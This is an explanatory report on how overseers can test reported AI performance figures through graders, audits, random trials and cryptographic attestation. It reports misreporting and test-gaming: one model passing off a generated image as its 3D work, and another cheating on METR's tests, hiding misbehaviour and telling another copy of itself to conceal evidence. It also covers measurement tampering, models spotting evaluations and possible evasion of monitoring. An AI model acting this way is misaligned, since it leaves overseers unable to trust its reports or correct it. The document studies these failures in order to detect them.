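The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a case from tests of AI on freelance design work. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, delivered a good-looking picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a building, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The picture looked better than the 3D model, and the difference is obvious once someone opens both files.

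METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports more troubling behaviour in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in incidents that METR observed or that OpenAI shared with it. In some, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide the evidence.

Such incidents are good evidence that capable models sometimes give false accounts of their work, but they don't show how often this happens. To estimate the rate, someone has to check a random sample of completion claims against the work itself, by running the program or opening the file. The result would apply only to similar tasks, since a claim that a program runs is much easier to check than a claim that an agent has read 40 documents carefully.

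A system can make a false claim without planning to deceive anyone. If graders in training tend to accept a confident final message and rarely test the program it describes, training will reward confident messages whether or not the program works, just as the retailer's rule rewarded bot B.

### Automated graders

Checking by hand is slow, so operators often use an automated grader instead. The Center for AI Safety built one for its tests of freelance work. The grader was itself an advanced agent that opened the files in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether they were acceptable to a client.

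The Center calibrated its grader on four earlier AI systems, setting the threshold so that the grader accepted 3.3% of their work overall, the same share that human judges had accepted. On two newer models, the grader "badly overshot", and the Center concluded that human judges remain necessary.

A grader can match the human acceptance rate without agreeing with the humans about individual cases. Suppose people accept 33 of 1,000 pieces of work, and the grader also accepts 33, but only 15 are the same. The grader has wrongly accepted 18 of the 967 bad pieces, or about 2%, and the totals match because it has also wrongly rejected 18 good ones. Now suppose a newer model produces more polished-looking work, and people accept 50 of its 1,000 pieces. If the polish leads the grader to accept 10% of the 950 bad ones, or 95 pieces, the reported rate will be at least 9.5% when the true rate is 5%.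 This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since the threshold was right only for the kind of work the Center had tested it on.

Graders may also prefer answers that resemble their own. A model that grades its own output, or that of a closely related model, may share the blind spot that caused a mistake because it learned from the same or similar data. An operator can test for this by having two models grade each other's work as well as their own, as in this invented example.

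| | Accepts model X's answers | Accepts model Y's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model X as grader | 70% | 62% |
| Model Y as grader | 61% | 69% |
| Human judges | 60% | 60% |

Each grader favors its own answers by 8 points. An operator that used only model X as grader would conclude that X was clearly better, although human judges find no difference. Comparing the two graders reveals this preference even without human judges, but not an error that both models make. The Center found a problem other than self-preference, since its grader matched the human rate on older models' work and then went wrong on new models' work.

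### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The metric itself depends on AI at several points. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

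By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages and other documents, and used its own models to rate them. Claude can therefore affect the index without doing more of the work, because it may write some of the documents used as evidence and it judges how much of the credit belongs to AI. An agent that documents every step could appear to have led a project that an engineer mostly worked out in her head. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

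How the records divide work into tasks could also affect Claude's share. If Claude leads 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks, and agents begin to log each of those 26 as two smaller tasks, the share becomes 52 of 126, or 41%, with no change in who does what. Weighting tasks by how long a person would take to do them would prevent this, but would require another estimate.

None of this makes it likely that so large a rise, from under 1% to 26%, is an illusion. But an overseer would need to know whether Anthropic used the same model and instructions for the February and August ratings, and how often people who had done the work agreed with those ratings.

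Staff surveys are not a much better check. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of employees' AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

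METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside and published its findings on 5 November 2026. In informal polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and because individual gains do not speed up the company by the same amount.

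The two numbers can both be right. If AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/12).

This equals 1.9 when *f* is about 52%. The calculation is only illustrative, because progress also depends on computing power and benchmark scores do not measure work done. It still shows why a legislator should not read "12 times as productive" as a forecast that models will improve 12 times as fast.

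METR's figure also relies partly on the company. The benchmark index is Anthropic's own version of one by Epoch AI, and METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. Still, the index uses test results instead of employees' impressions. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

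### GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores

Outside testers who run their own tests can still get an unreliable figure if the model interferes with the test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test contained over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

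METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
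| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given, and outside the test's reliable range |

An invented example shows how a minority of attempts can have such an effect. A model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating attempts | Other failures |
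|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70% on 4-hour tasks to 30% on 16-hour tasks. It passes 50% at about 8 hours, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 80% at 16 hours, so the 50% horizon can only be guessed at by extrapolating to tasks longer than any in the test. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 60% at 16 hours, based on only five attempts. The scoring rule matters so much because the cheating is concentrated in the longest tasks, which determine the result.

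Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks without cheating, and leaving them out assumes that it would have solved them as often as other tasks of the same length. As with the silent customers, the record doesn't show whether either assumption is correct. METR's standard method is the right one for judging whether the model can be trusted with a job, since a client has no use for a faked result, but it may underestimate how dangerous a model could be.

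METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Because its independent measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by Sol's developer, OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model.

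### Measurement tampering

Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system makes the measurements show success without bringing about the result they are meant to indicate. In a hypothetical warehouse, three records show that a parcel has left: a barcode scan, a change in the van's weight and a message from the driver. If each record wrongly shows a departure for 5% of the parcels that stayed behind, independently of the others, all three will be wrong for only one such parcel in 8,000. But if the same AI system can write to all three, a single fault or manipulation can falsify them together, and their agreement is little better evidence than one record alone.

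Tampering is hard to detect because successful tampering produces the same measurements as real success. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger and colleagues built datasets that represent the problem and tested techniques for telling the two apart. One technique was probing, which looks for signs of tampering in a model's internal calculations instead of its output. Some simple techniques outperformed the baselines but left considerable room for improvement. They added that datasets closer to the structure and difficulty of real tampering had yet to be built.

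By 2026, evaluators no longer had to construct examples, because models such as Sol produced them during ordinary tests. METR had access to Sol's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers. It credits OpenAI with not training the model against this reasoning, because a model that loses reward for suspicious-looking thoughts may learn to omit them without changing its behavior. It also credits the company's extensive monitoring of the model's internal use, which revealed relevant incidents.

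These methods found a good deal of misbehaviour, but METR can report only the cheating it detected. METR finds it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If future models show much less open misbehaviour, METR says it could become more concerned, because they may have learned to evade detection. If a developer made a low number of detected incidents a goal, that number would become harder to interpret. METR thinks that ruling out evasion requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

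### Inflation without intent

An inflated figure alone is not evidence of falsification. Bot B's 85% is inflated even though the staff are honest, the log is accurate and the retailer adopted its rule before it had heard of either bot. GPT-4o became sycophantic although OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy. To show that people deliberately falsified a result, an investigator needs evidence, such as an email or a deleted entry, that someone knew the true result and reported a different one. The nearest equivalent for a model is a chain of thought in which it plans to hide a failure. That is strong evidence, but its absence proves little, because a model's written reasoning may be incomplete.

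The remedies differ too. The retailer has to stop counting silence as success, or find out what happened to the silent customers. Punishing lies would not change the retailer's choice, because nobody lied. If an agent conceals its failures, the operator needs records that the agent cannot write to or delete, as well as a better definition of success.

An honest error can also become deception while the figure stays the same. If the retailer learns that bot B loses 400 of every 1,000 customers but keeps advertising that the bot solves 85% of their problems, the retailer is misleading its overseers, even though the log and the counting rule have not changed.

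## How can an overseer test a reported figure?

A regulator who reads that the retailer's bot B solves 85% of customers' problems can test the claim herself, but her access limits how thoroughly she can do so. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A company's own teams can inspect the model and its training data, while outside researchers can only send requests and read the answers. Regulators fall in between because they may obtain documents or logs.

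| Access | Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Comparing definitions, thresholds and reports | Changed rules and contradictions | Errors that all the published figures share |
| Users | Complaints, individual reports, surveys | Kinds of failure nobody expected | How common a failure is, unless the sample is random |
| The service | Test cases with a known answer | Failures on the requests tested | Failures on other requests, and systems that recognise a test |
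| Logs | Recalculation and an audit sample | Counting errors and wrong labels | Events that nobody logged |
| Control over deployment | Random assignment | The system's own effect | Effects that spread from one group to the other |

### Comparing published figures

The easiest test needs only old copies of the operator's definitions. If a rate jumps in the month the rule changes, the overseer can ask the operator to calculate that month's rate under both rules. If the old rule gives 55% and the new one 70%, the rule change accounts for all 15 points. This test can't detect a chatbot that makes more customers give up while the rule stays the same.

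Where a law sets a threshold, the overseer can look for bunching, in which more companies report values just on the favourable side than just beyond it. Suppose 20 companies report user counts within a million of a legal limit, and 16 of them are below it. If each company were equally likely to land on either side, 16 or more would fall below the limit only about 0.6% of the time.

Small companies outnumber large ones, so an overseer should expect slightly more reports below the limit even if every company reports honestly. An overseer also can't tell from bunching which companies misreported, or whether any did, since a company can stay below a limit honestly by restricting a feature. The test also needs many companies, and there are probably too few services near 45 million users for bunching to show. The European Commission initially designated only 17 very large platforms under the DSA,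 according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023).

A single implausible figure can be more informative. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands for the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared this with the number of people and businesses that could conceivably count as users: 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and 2 million tourists a month. YouTube's figure is 1.65 times their sum. Google, which owns YouTube, says overcounting is possible because privacy protections limit its ability to track people across devices. But Trujillo and colleagues point out that the figures cover signed-in users, whom Google should be able to recognise on any device.

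### Checking one report against another

The DSA requires platforms to report their moderation in two ways. They send a short record of each decision to a public EU database and publish periodic reports with totals. Since July 2025 the reports have had to follow a common template, which allowed Trujillo and colleagues to compare the two sources by computer. They used 630 million database records from eight social media platforms. The table shows each source's count of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The two counts should match.

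| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

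A mismatch means that at least one figure is wrong or that the two count different things, but it doesn't show which. The database holds 1.76 million Snapchat actions that followed users' notices, while Snapchat's report lists only 2,961, so the company may have classified some actions differently in the two places. Even if all 1.76 million belonged in the table, they would account for less than a tenth of Snapchat's gap.

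The earlier study had compared the same two sources by hand, using data from 2023. TikTok reported that software alone made 45% of its removals, but the figure in the database was 95% for a partly overlapping period. Snapchat had recorded notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with official status under the DSA, before any organisation had that status. The researchers traced this to a Snapchat programme of the same name and considered it an honest mistake.

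An overseer can also compare figures within one report. YouTube reports that its automated moderation of users' posts is 98.9% accurate but catches 0.15% of violating posts (its recall). Both figures can be true if only about 1% of posts violate the rules, because software that approves everything would then be right about 99% of the time. The recall is so low that a regulator should first ask how YouTube calculated it.

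Agreement between two reports is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. Facebook's totals nearly match across two reports, but both totals come from Meta's own records, so a post that its moderators wrongly removed is counted in both.

### Reports from users

A system's users may notice failures that its operator never thought to measure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent channel for reporting them. Anyone affected by a particular system could describe a bad experience, and an administrator would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerges. The administrator could be the operator, a business customer or an outside body.

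One proposed model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States, to which people report health problems after a vaccination. Officials investigate if a problem is reported more often than they would expect from its normal frequency. Similarly, staff reports about an AI tool that writes up medical appointments might reveal that it makes mistakes when a patient has to take a medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the developer.

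Dai and colleagues argue that the sycophancy of ChatGPT's April 2025 update was discovered through an informal version of this process, when many users posted similar complaints online. But sycophancy was easy to report on social media because it affected many kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A flaw that lacks both traits may go unnoticed.

A formal channel would still depend on who chooses to report. Suppose a chatbot insults 1,000 people and gives 10,000 people a wrong refund deadline. If 5% of the first group and 0.2% of the second report it, the administrator receives 50 reports of insults and 20 of wrong deadlines, although wrong deadlines are ten times as common. The number of reports can also rise because a newspaper mentioned the channel.

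An overseer can learn more from complaints by asking the operator how it labelled each complainant's case. If 200 customers complain that the retailer's bot never solved their problem, and the retailer had counted 150 of those cases as resolved, its rule for counting resolutions produces false ones. The overseer still can't calculate the rate of false resolutions, because satisfied customers have no reason to complain.

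A survey of randomly chosen members of the public avoids that problem and reaches customers who gave up on the company, but it is expensive. If 5% of adults have used the retailer's chatbot, a survey of 2,000 adults will find only about 100 users, which gives a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. People may also misremember or refuse to answer.

### Test cases

An overseer with access to the service can pose as a customer. She can order a jacket, return it, have the refund sent to an expired card and ask the chatbot for help. Because she set up the problem, she knows whether the chatbot solved it. Senator Warren's staff used this method when they phoned Social Security.

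If she runs 60 such tests and the chatbot fails none of them, she can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 5% of cases of that kind. Because her results apply only to the kinds of cases she tried, estimating the overall rate also requires knowing how often real customers bring each kind of problem. She would usually have to ask the operator for that information.

A system may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as an example of a manipulated test. The cars' software recognised laboratory conditions and reduced emissions only there. An AI model can behave this way even if its engineers are honest. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Tests should therefore resemble real requests in wording,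 timing and account history.

When an overseer tests a system by posing as a customer, fake orders take up staff time, and a fake message to a crisis service could delay help for someone in danger. For such services, the overseer should agree on the tests with a few people at the operator who don't run the system.

### Recalculating and following up

Once an overseer has the logs, she can recalculate the figure. This finds double counting and cases the operator dropped from the denominator, but it doesn't check whether the operator labeled the cases correctly. To check the labels, she needs an audit sample, which is a random set of cases whose true outcomes someone establishes independently of those labels.

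Take the earlier example of 1,000 conversations. Customers confirmed a solution in 350 of them, staff took over 300, and 350 ended in silence, so the true resolution rate could be anywhere from 35% to 70%. An auditor draws 100 of the silent conversations at random, follows them up and finds that the chatbot solved 40. Her estimate is

(350 + 350 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 49%.

Another random sample of 100 would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error of the 40% is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100), or 4.9 points. Silent conversations make up 35% of the total, so the standard error of the overall rate is 0.35 × 4.9 = 1.7 points. The 95% interval extends about twice that on either side, from 45.6% to 52.4%, so the 100 telephone calls have narrowed the range from 35 points to about 7. The interval narrows further, to about 46–52%, if the auditor accounts for having checked 100 of only 350.

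This calculation assumes that she learned the outcome of all 100. Suppose that only 60 customers answer, and 24 of them say that the chatbot solved their problem. That is still 40%, so the estimate is still 49%. But if the chatbot solved none of the other 40 customers' problems, the share is 24 out of 100 and the overall rate is 43.4%. If it solved all of them, the overall rate is 57.4%. Non-response therefore leaves a range of 14 points, even before sampling error.

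Calling more people does not shrink that range. If the auditor telephoned all 350 silent customers and 60% answered, the range would still be 14 points wide. She should spend her money finding out what happened to the people who didn't answer. For refunds, she can check the payment records, which don't depend on customers answering.

She should also check some of the confirmed cases, because those labels can be wrong too. If her checks are unevenly spread, she has to weight them. Suppose that a log holds 6,000 English and 1,000 Spanish conversations, and she checks 100 of each. She finds that the chatbot solved 60 of the English ones and 30 of the Spanish ones. Pooling the sample gives 45%, but the rate for the whole log is

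(6,000 × 0.60 + 1,000 × 0.30) / 7,000 = 56%.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) recommends recording each case's probability of being audited, which makes this weighting possible later. It also recommends a minimum audit rate in every segment, such as each language or task type, because an overall rate can look adequate while some segments are never audited.

### When the operator expects an audit

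An operator that knows which cases an auditor will check can improve those cases and neglect the rest. Researchers often model this as a game in which the auditor announces a rule for choosing cases and the operator decides where to be careful. The operator can safely be less careful with any group of cases that the rule never selects, so the auditor does better by giving every case some chance of selection. This works even if the operator knows those chances, as long as it can't predict which cases will be drawn.

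The auditor should get a complete copy of the operator's labels before she draws her sample of 100 conversations. If she names the conversations first, staff can quietly correct the labels on those 100.

Random checks easily catch widespread falsification but are likely to miss rare falsification. If an operator has falsified 2% of its labels, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one false label. If it has falsified one in a thousand, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Falsification that rare would barely change a resolution rate, but it could hide most of the deaths in a safety record. For rare and serious events, the auditor should compare the log with outside sources such as hospital or police records.

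The auditor can also bias the result by choosing when to stop sampling. If she calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each fifth of her sample and stops as soon as one excludes the operator's figure, she will reject a correct figure about 14% of the time instead of 5%. An auditor who wants to please the operator can accept an incorrect figure by stopping when the results look good. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Alternatively, she can fix the sample size in advance.

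### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

If an auditor knows how often an automated grader makes each kind of mistake, she can correct the rate it reports.

Suppose a grader reports that a chatbot resolved 80% of a very large number of conversations. An auditor draws 220 of them at random and has people determine what happened in each.

| | Grader accepted | Grader rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
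| Solved | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Not solved | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 176 | 44 | 220 |

The grader recognises 152 of 160 true successes, or 95%, which statisticians call its sensitivity. It recognises 36 of 60 failures, or 60%, its specificity. Let *t* be the true success rate, *a* the sensitivity, *b* the specificity and *r* the rate that the grader reports. The grader accepts a share *a* of the successes and wrongly accepts a share 1 − *b* of the failures, so

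*r* = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*).

Collecting the terms with *t* gives *r* = (1 − *b*) + *t* × (*a* + *b* − 1), and therefore

*t* = (*r* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%.

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to correct for errors in medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This grader overstates any true rate below 89% and understates any above it. A poor chatbot therefore gains more from the grader's mistakes than a good chatbot does.

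The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *a* and *b*. In the example, *b* comes from 60 failures. The corrected rate would be 70% if the grader had rejected three fewer of them and 75% if it had rejected three more. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty, and their formula for large samples gives a margin of about 7.6 points either side of 73%.

The margin grows as the denominator, *a* + *b* − 1, approaches zero. At zero, the grader is as likely to accept a failure as a success, so its reported rate contains no information about the chatbot.

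### Prediction-powered inference

The auditor could have used only the 220 human labels. They also give 73%, with a margin of 5.9 points, smaller than the correction formula's 7.6. Prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many model predictions, makes better use of the same data.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction over all the cases and subtract the average error found in the labelled sample:

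estimate = grader's rate in the whole log − (grader's rate in the sample − true rate in the sample).

Suppose that, by luck, a sample contains too many easy conversations. People find that the chatbot solved 75% of the sample, while the grader accepts 82%, so the grader overestimates by 7 points. It accepted 80% of the whole log, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 7 = 73%. The human labels alone would have given 75%.

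The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors / *n* + variance of the grader's labels / *N*),

where *n* is the number of cases that people checked and *N* the number that only the grader labelled. When *N* is very large, the second term almost disappears. The first is small if the grader's errors vary less than the outcomes themselves. With the 220 conversations in the table, the margin is about 4.9 points.

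*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by choosing how much weight to give the grader. If the grader is useless, the weight falls to zero and only the human labels count. In the example, the best weight is 0.68 and the margin is about 4.7 points. An auditor without a grader would need 352 human labels for the same precision. At $20 per label, the grader saves her $2,640.

The method doesn't require the grader to be accurate, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the same population, or a sample with known selection probabilities that the auditor can correct for. The grader must also not have learned from the labels used to test it, because its errors would look smaller than they are. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator for averages is an old one from survey sampling.

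### How much a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a model grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of removing the grader's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A new chatbot may well be better than the model grading it, so an operator should budget for human labelling with every major release.

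Dorner and colleagues also show why a high agreement rate between a grader and people is poor evidence that a reported success rate is accurate. A grader that agrees with people on 90% of cases can still misstate the rate by 10 points if all its mistakes go the same way. The true success rates of two chatbots graded like this could differ by almost 20 points, and the chatbots could still be ranked in the wrong order.

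An operator may be able to measure a grader's errors once and reuse the result if only the chatbot's success rate changes. Suppose the true rate in the example falls from 73% to 50%. The grader's reported rate is then 67.5%, and the correction formula still gives exactly 50% with the old values of *a* and *b*. Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels here, because subtracting the old average error of 7.3 points would give 60%. Lee and colleagues count this stability as an advantage of the older formula.

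Reuse fails if the new chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot. For example, bot A might solve 70% of its cases and bot B 65%, but the grader might recognise only 40% of B's failures, compared with 60% of A's, because B's wrong answers are more polished.

| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 70% | 65% |
| Grader's rate | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 77.7% |

The grader's raw rates put B ahead by about 4 points, and the correction widens B's false lead to almost 8. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal with two real models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on a standard set of exam questions. For one grader on the biology questions, *a* + *b* − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. An estimate that used the same error rates for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence.

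Fiedler advises measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, though this measurement uses up part of the expected saving. In his simulations, PPI++ with labels from the model under evaluation was much more reliable than a shared correction. The grader's errors also affect how many human labels an overseer needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat predictions as true labels choose samples that are too small, and provides software for calculating the number required.

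### Randomly withholding or varying the system

Even a perfectly measured resolution rate doesn't show what a system contributes. Suppose a chatbot solves 80% of simple problems and 40% of hard ones. In March, half the problems are simple, and the rate is 60%. In April, after an update, 65% are simple, and the rate is 66%. The retailer could easily credit the update with the 6-point increase, even though it came entirely from the larger share of simple problems.

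If the retailer had randomly assigned half of April's customers to the old version, both groups would have had about the same mix of problems, and each would have had a rate of about 66%. Random assignment removes the need to list everything that might have changed, including things nobody recorded.

The retailer can test whether the chatbot helps at all by withholding it from some customers. Suppose it sends 1,000 customers with refund problems to the chatbot and 1,000 straight to an employee. Ten days later, 82% of the first group and 85% of the second have received their refunds. The chatbot seems to do 3 points worse, but the 95% interval runs from about 6 points worse to slightly better. With 4,000 customers in each group and the same results, the interval would be about 1 to 5 points worse.

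The retailer has to compare everyone it assigned to each group, including customers who left the chatbot and phoned instead. If it dropped those customers, the comparison would leave out many of the chatbot's failures.

Random assignment can still miss effects that spread between the groups. If the chatbot takes half the enquiries, employees have shorter queues and may do better work for the other half. The trial would then understate what the chatbot contributes to the whole service. Assigning whole branches or weeks at random reduces this problem but requires a longer trial because there are fewer units to compare.

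The ethical objection depends on what people lose. Few would mind speaking to an employee about a refund, but withholding a sepsis warning could kill a patient. Withholding a system is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps and an independent committee can stop the trial early. If a hospital group can't install a new system everywhere at once, it can choose the order at random and use the wards still waiting as a comparison. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly called for guidance on methods such as field studies.

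### What cryptography and secure hardware can attest

An operator may refuse to hand over its logs because they contain customers' secrets. It can instead use cryptography to prove how it calculated a figure. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the log, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. It can then supply a zero-knowledge proof that a stated program, run on the log with that fingerprint, counted 4,900 resolutions in 7,000 conversations. The overseer can check this proof without seeing any of the conversations.

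Secure hardware offers a similar assurance. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. It can sign a statement of which program ran inside it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading a model, the audit program and the test data into such an environment, running the test and publishing a signed result. Overseers then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, but not the auditor's staff or computers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) emphasises this advantage.

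The computation needed for a technical check of a reported figure depends mainly on the size of the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that zero-knowledge proofs for small models that work on tables of data took less than a second to produce and 135 to 327 milliseconds to verify. It also cites secure-hardware systems that took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computation, but those measurements used two older image-recognition models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* calls zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

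Counting labels takes far less computation than running a language model. An operator could therefore probably prove with little computation that it counted the labels correctly, but proving that a large automated grader produced them would be much harder.

Opinions differ on whether secure hardware can close that gap. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running the whole process of adapting or using a large model inside such hardware as impractical, because memory is limited and the process slows down. It proposes that the provider commit to a record of its computation and let an auditor recheck randomly chosen parts. Checking only a sample takes much less time. If producing an answer takes 1 millisecond and proving it takes 1,000, then producing every answer and proving a random 1% of them takes an average of 11 milliseconds per answer. However, the sample may miss rare cheating.

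None of these methods shows that the log is accurate. If the software recorded a customer's silence as a resolution, a proof will confirm only that the operator counted that false label correctly. The fingerprint guarantees only that nobody has changed the log since the operator published the fingerprint. Publishing a new fingerprint every day would prevent an operator from deleting bad conversations after hearing of an audit, but the operator could still leave them out of the log before publishing that day's fingerprint.

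Customers can help check whether a log is complete. If the chatbot gives each customer a receipt number, an auditor can collect receipts and look for them in the log whose fingerprint the operator published. If the operator has left out 1% of conversations at random, 300 randomly chosen receipts have a 95% chance of exposing at least one gap. An operator that leaves out only conversations with people unlikely to keep a receipt could still avoid detection.

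## Do independent auditors and penalties make reports more accurate?

An auditor with full access to an operator's logs may still write a flattering report if she depends on the operator for her next contract. A high resolution rate attracts customers to the operator. If the operator also chooses and pays the auditor, auditors known for finding problems will lose work to those known for overlooking them.

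Suppose an auditor earns $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for four more years if this year's report is favourable. An honest but unfavourable report would put $400,000 at risk. If a false report has a 2% chance of being discovered, the punishment would have to cost the auditor more than $20 million to outweigh that loss. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but they would have a financial incentive not to be.

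The best-measured evidence on this problem comes from pollution control, where researchers could measure pollution themselves and compare it with what auditors and local governments had reported.

### When a company gains by reporting itself

A regulator can sometimes get honest reports without inspecting everyone. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyse a law under which a company that admits a harmful act pays a smaller but certain penalty. A company that says nothing pays a larger penalty if an inspector catches it. Let *r* be the penalty for admitting the act, *p* the chance of an inspection and *s* the penalty after being caught. A company that cares only about its average cost will report if

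*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

In an invented example, a regulator inspects 20% of companies and fines each offender it finds $1 million. Staying silent costs an offender $200,000 on average, so it will report its violation if the fine for a self-reported violation is $200,000 or less.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies have broken the rule. Without self-reporting, the regulator makes 200 inspections, catches about 60 offenders and collects $60 million. With self-reporting, all 300 offenders come forward and pay $200,000 each, which is also $60 million. The regulator then inspects only 20% of the remaining 700 companies, which takes 140 inspections. Breaking the rule costs a company the same on average under both systems, so the saving does not weaken deterrence. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger fine.

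The arrangement fails if the discount for reporting is too small. If inspectors overlook a quarter of the breaches they should find, staying silent costs an offender only $150,000 on average, so there is no financial reason to report and pay a $200,000 penalty. Kaplow and Shavell add that some offenders underestimate the chance of an inspection, some know that their own chance is unusually low, and others do not realise that they have broken a rule.

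Handling the reports also costs money. At $10,000 per inspection, each confession saves the regulator an average of $2,000, but the regulator must process a payment from every offender instead of one in five. If processing a payment costs more than $2,500, self-reporting loses money. It also saves little where one officer can watch many people at once, as on a road. The police would need the same number of patrols even if some drivers reported in advance that they would speed.

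This theory fits serious-incident reports better than performance rates. A developer usually knows if its model has caused a death, and it can be legally punished for concealing it. A retailer that counts silent customers as satisfied may sincerely believe its resolution rate, so it knows of no error to report.

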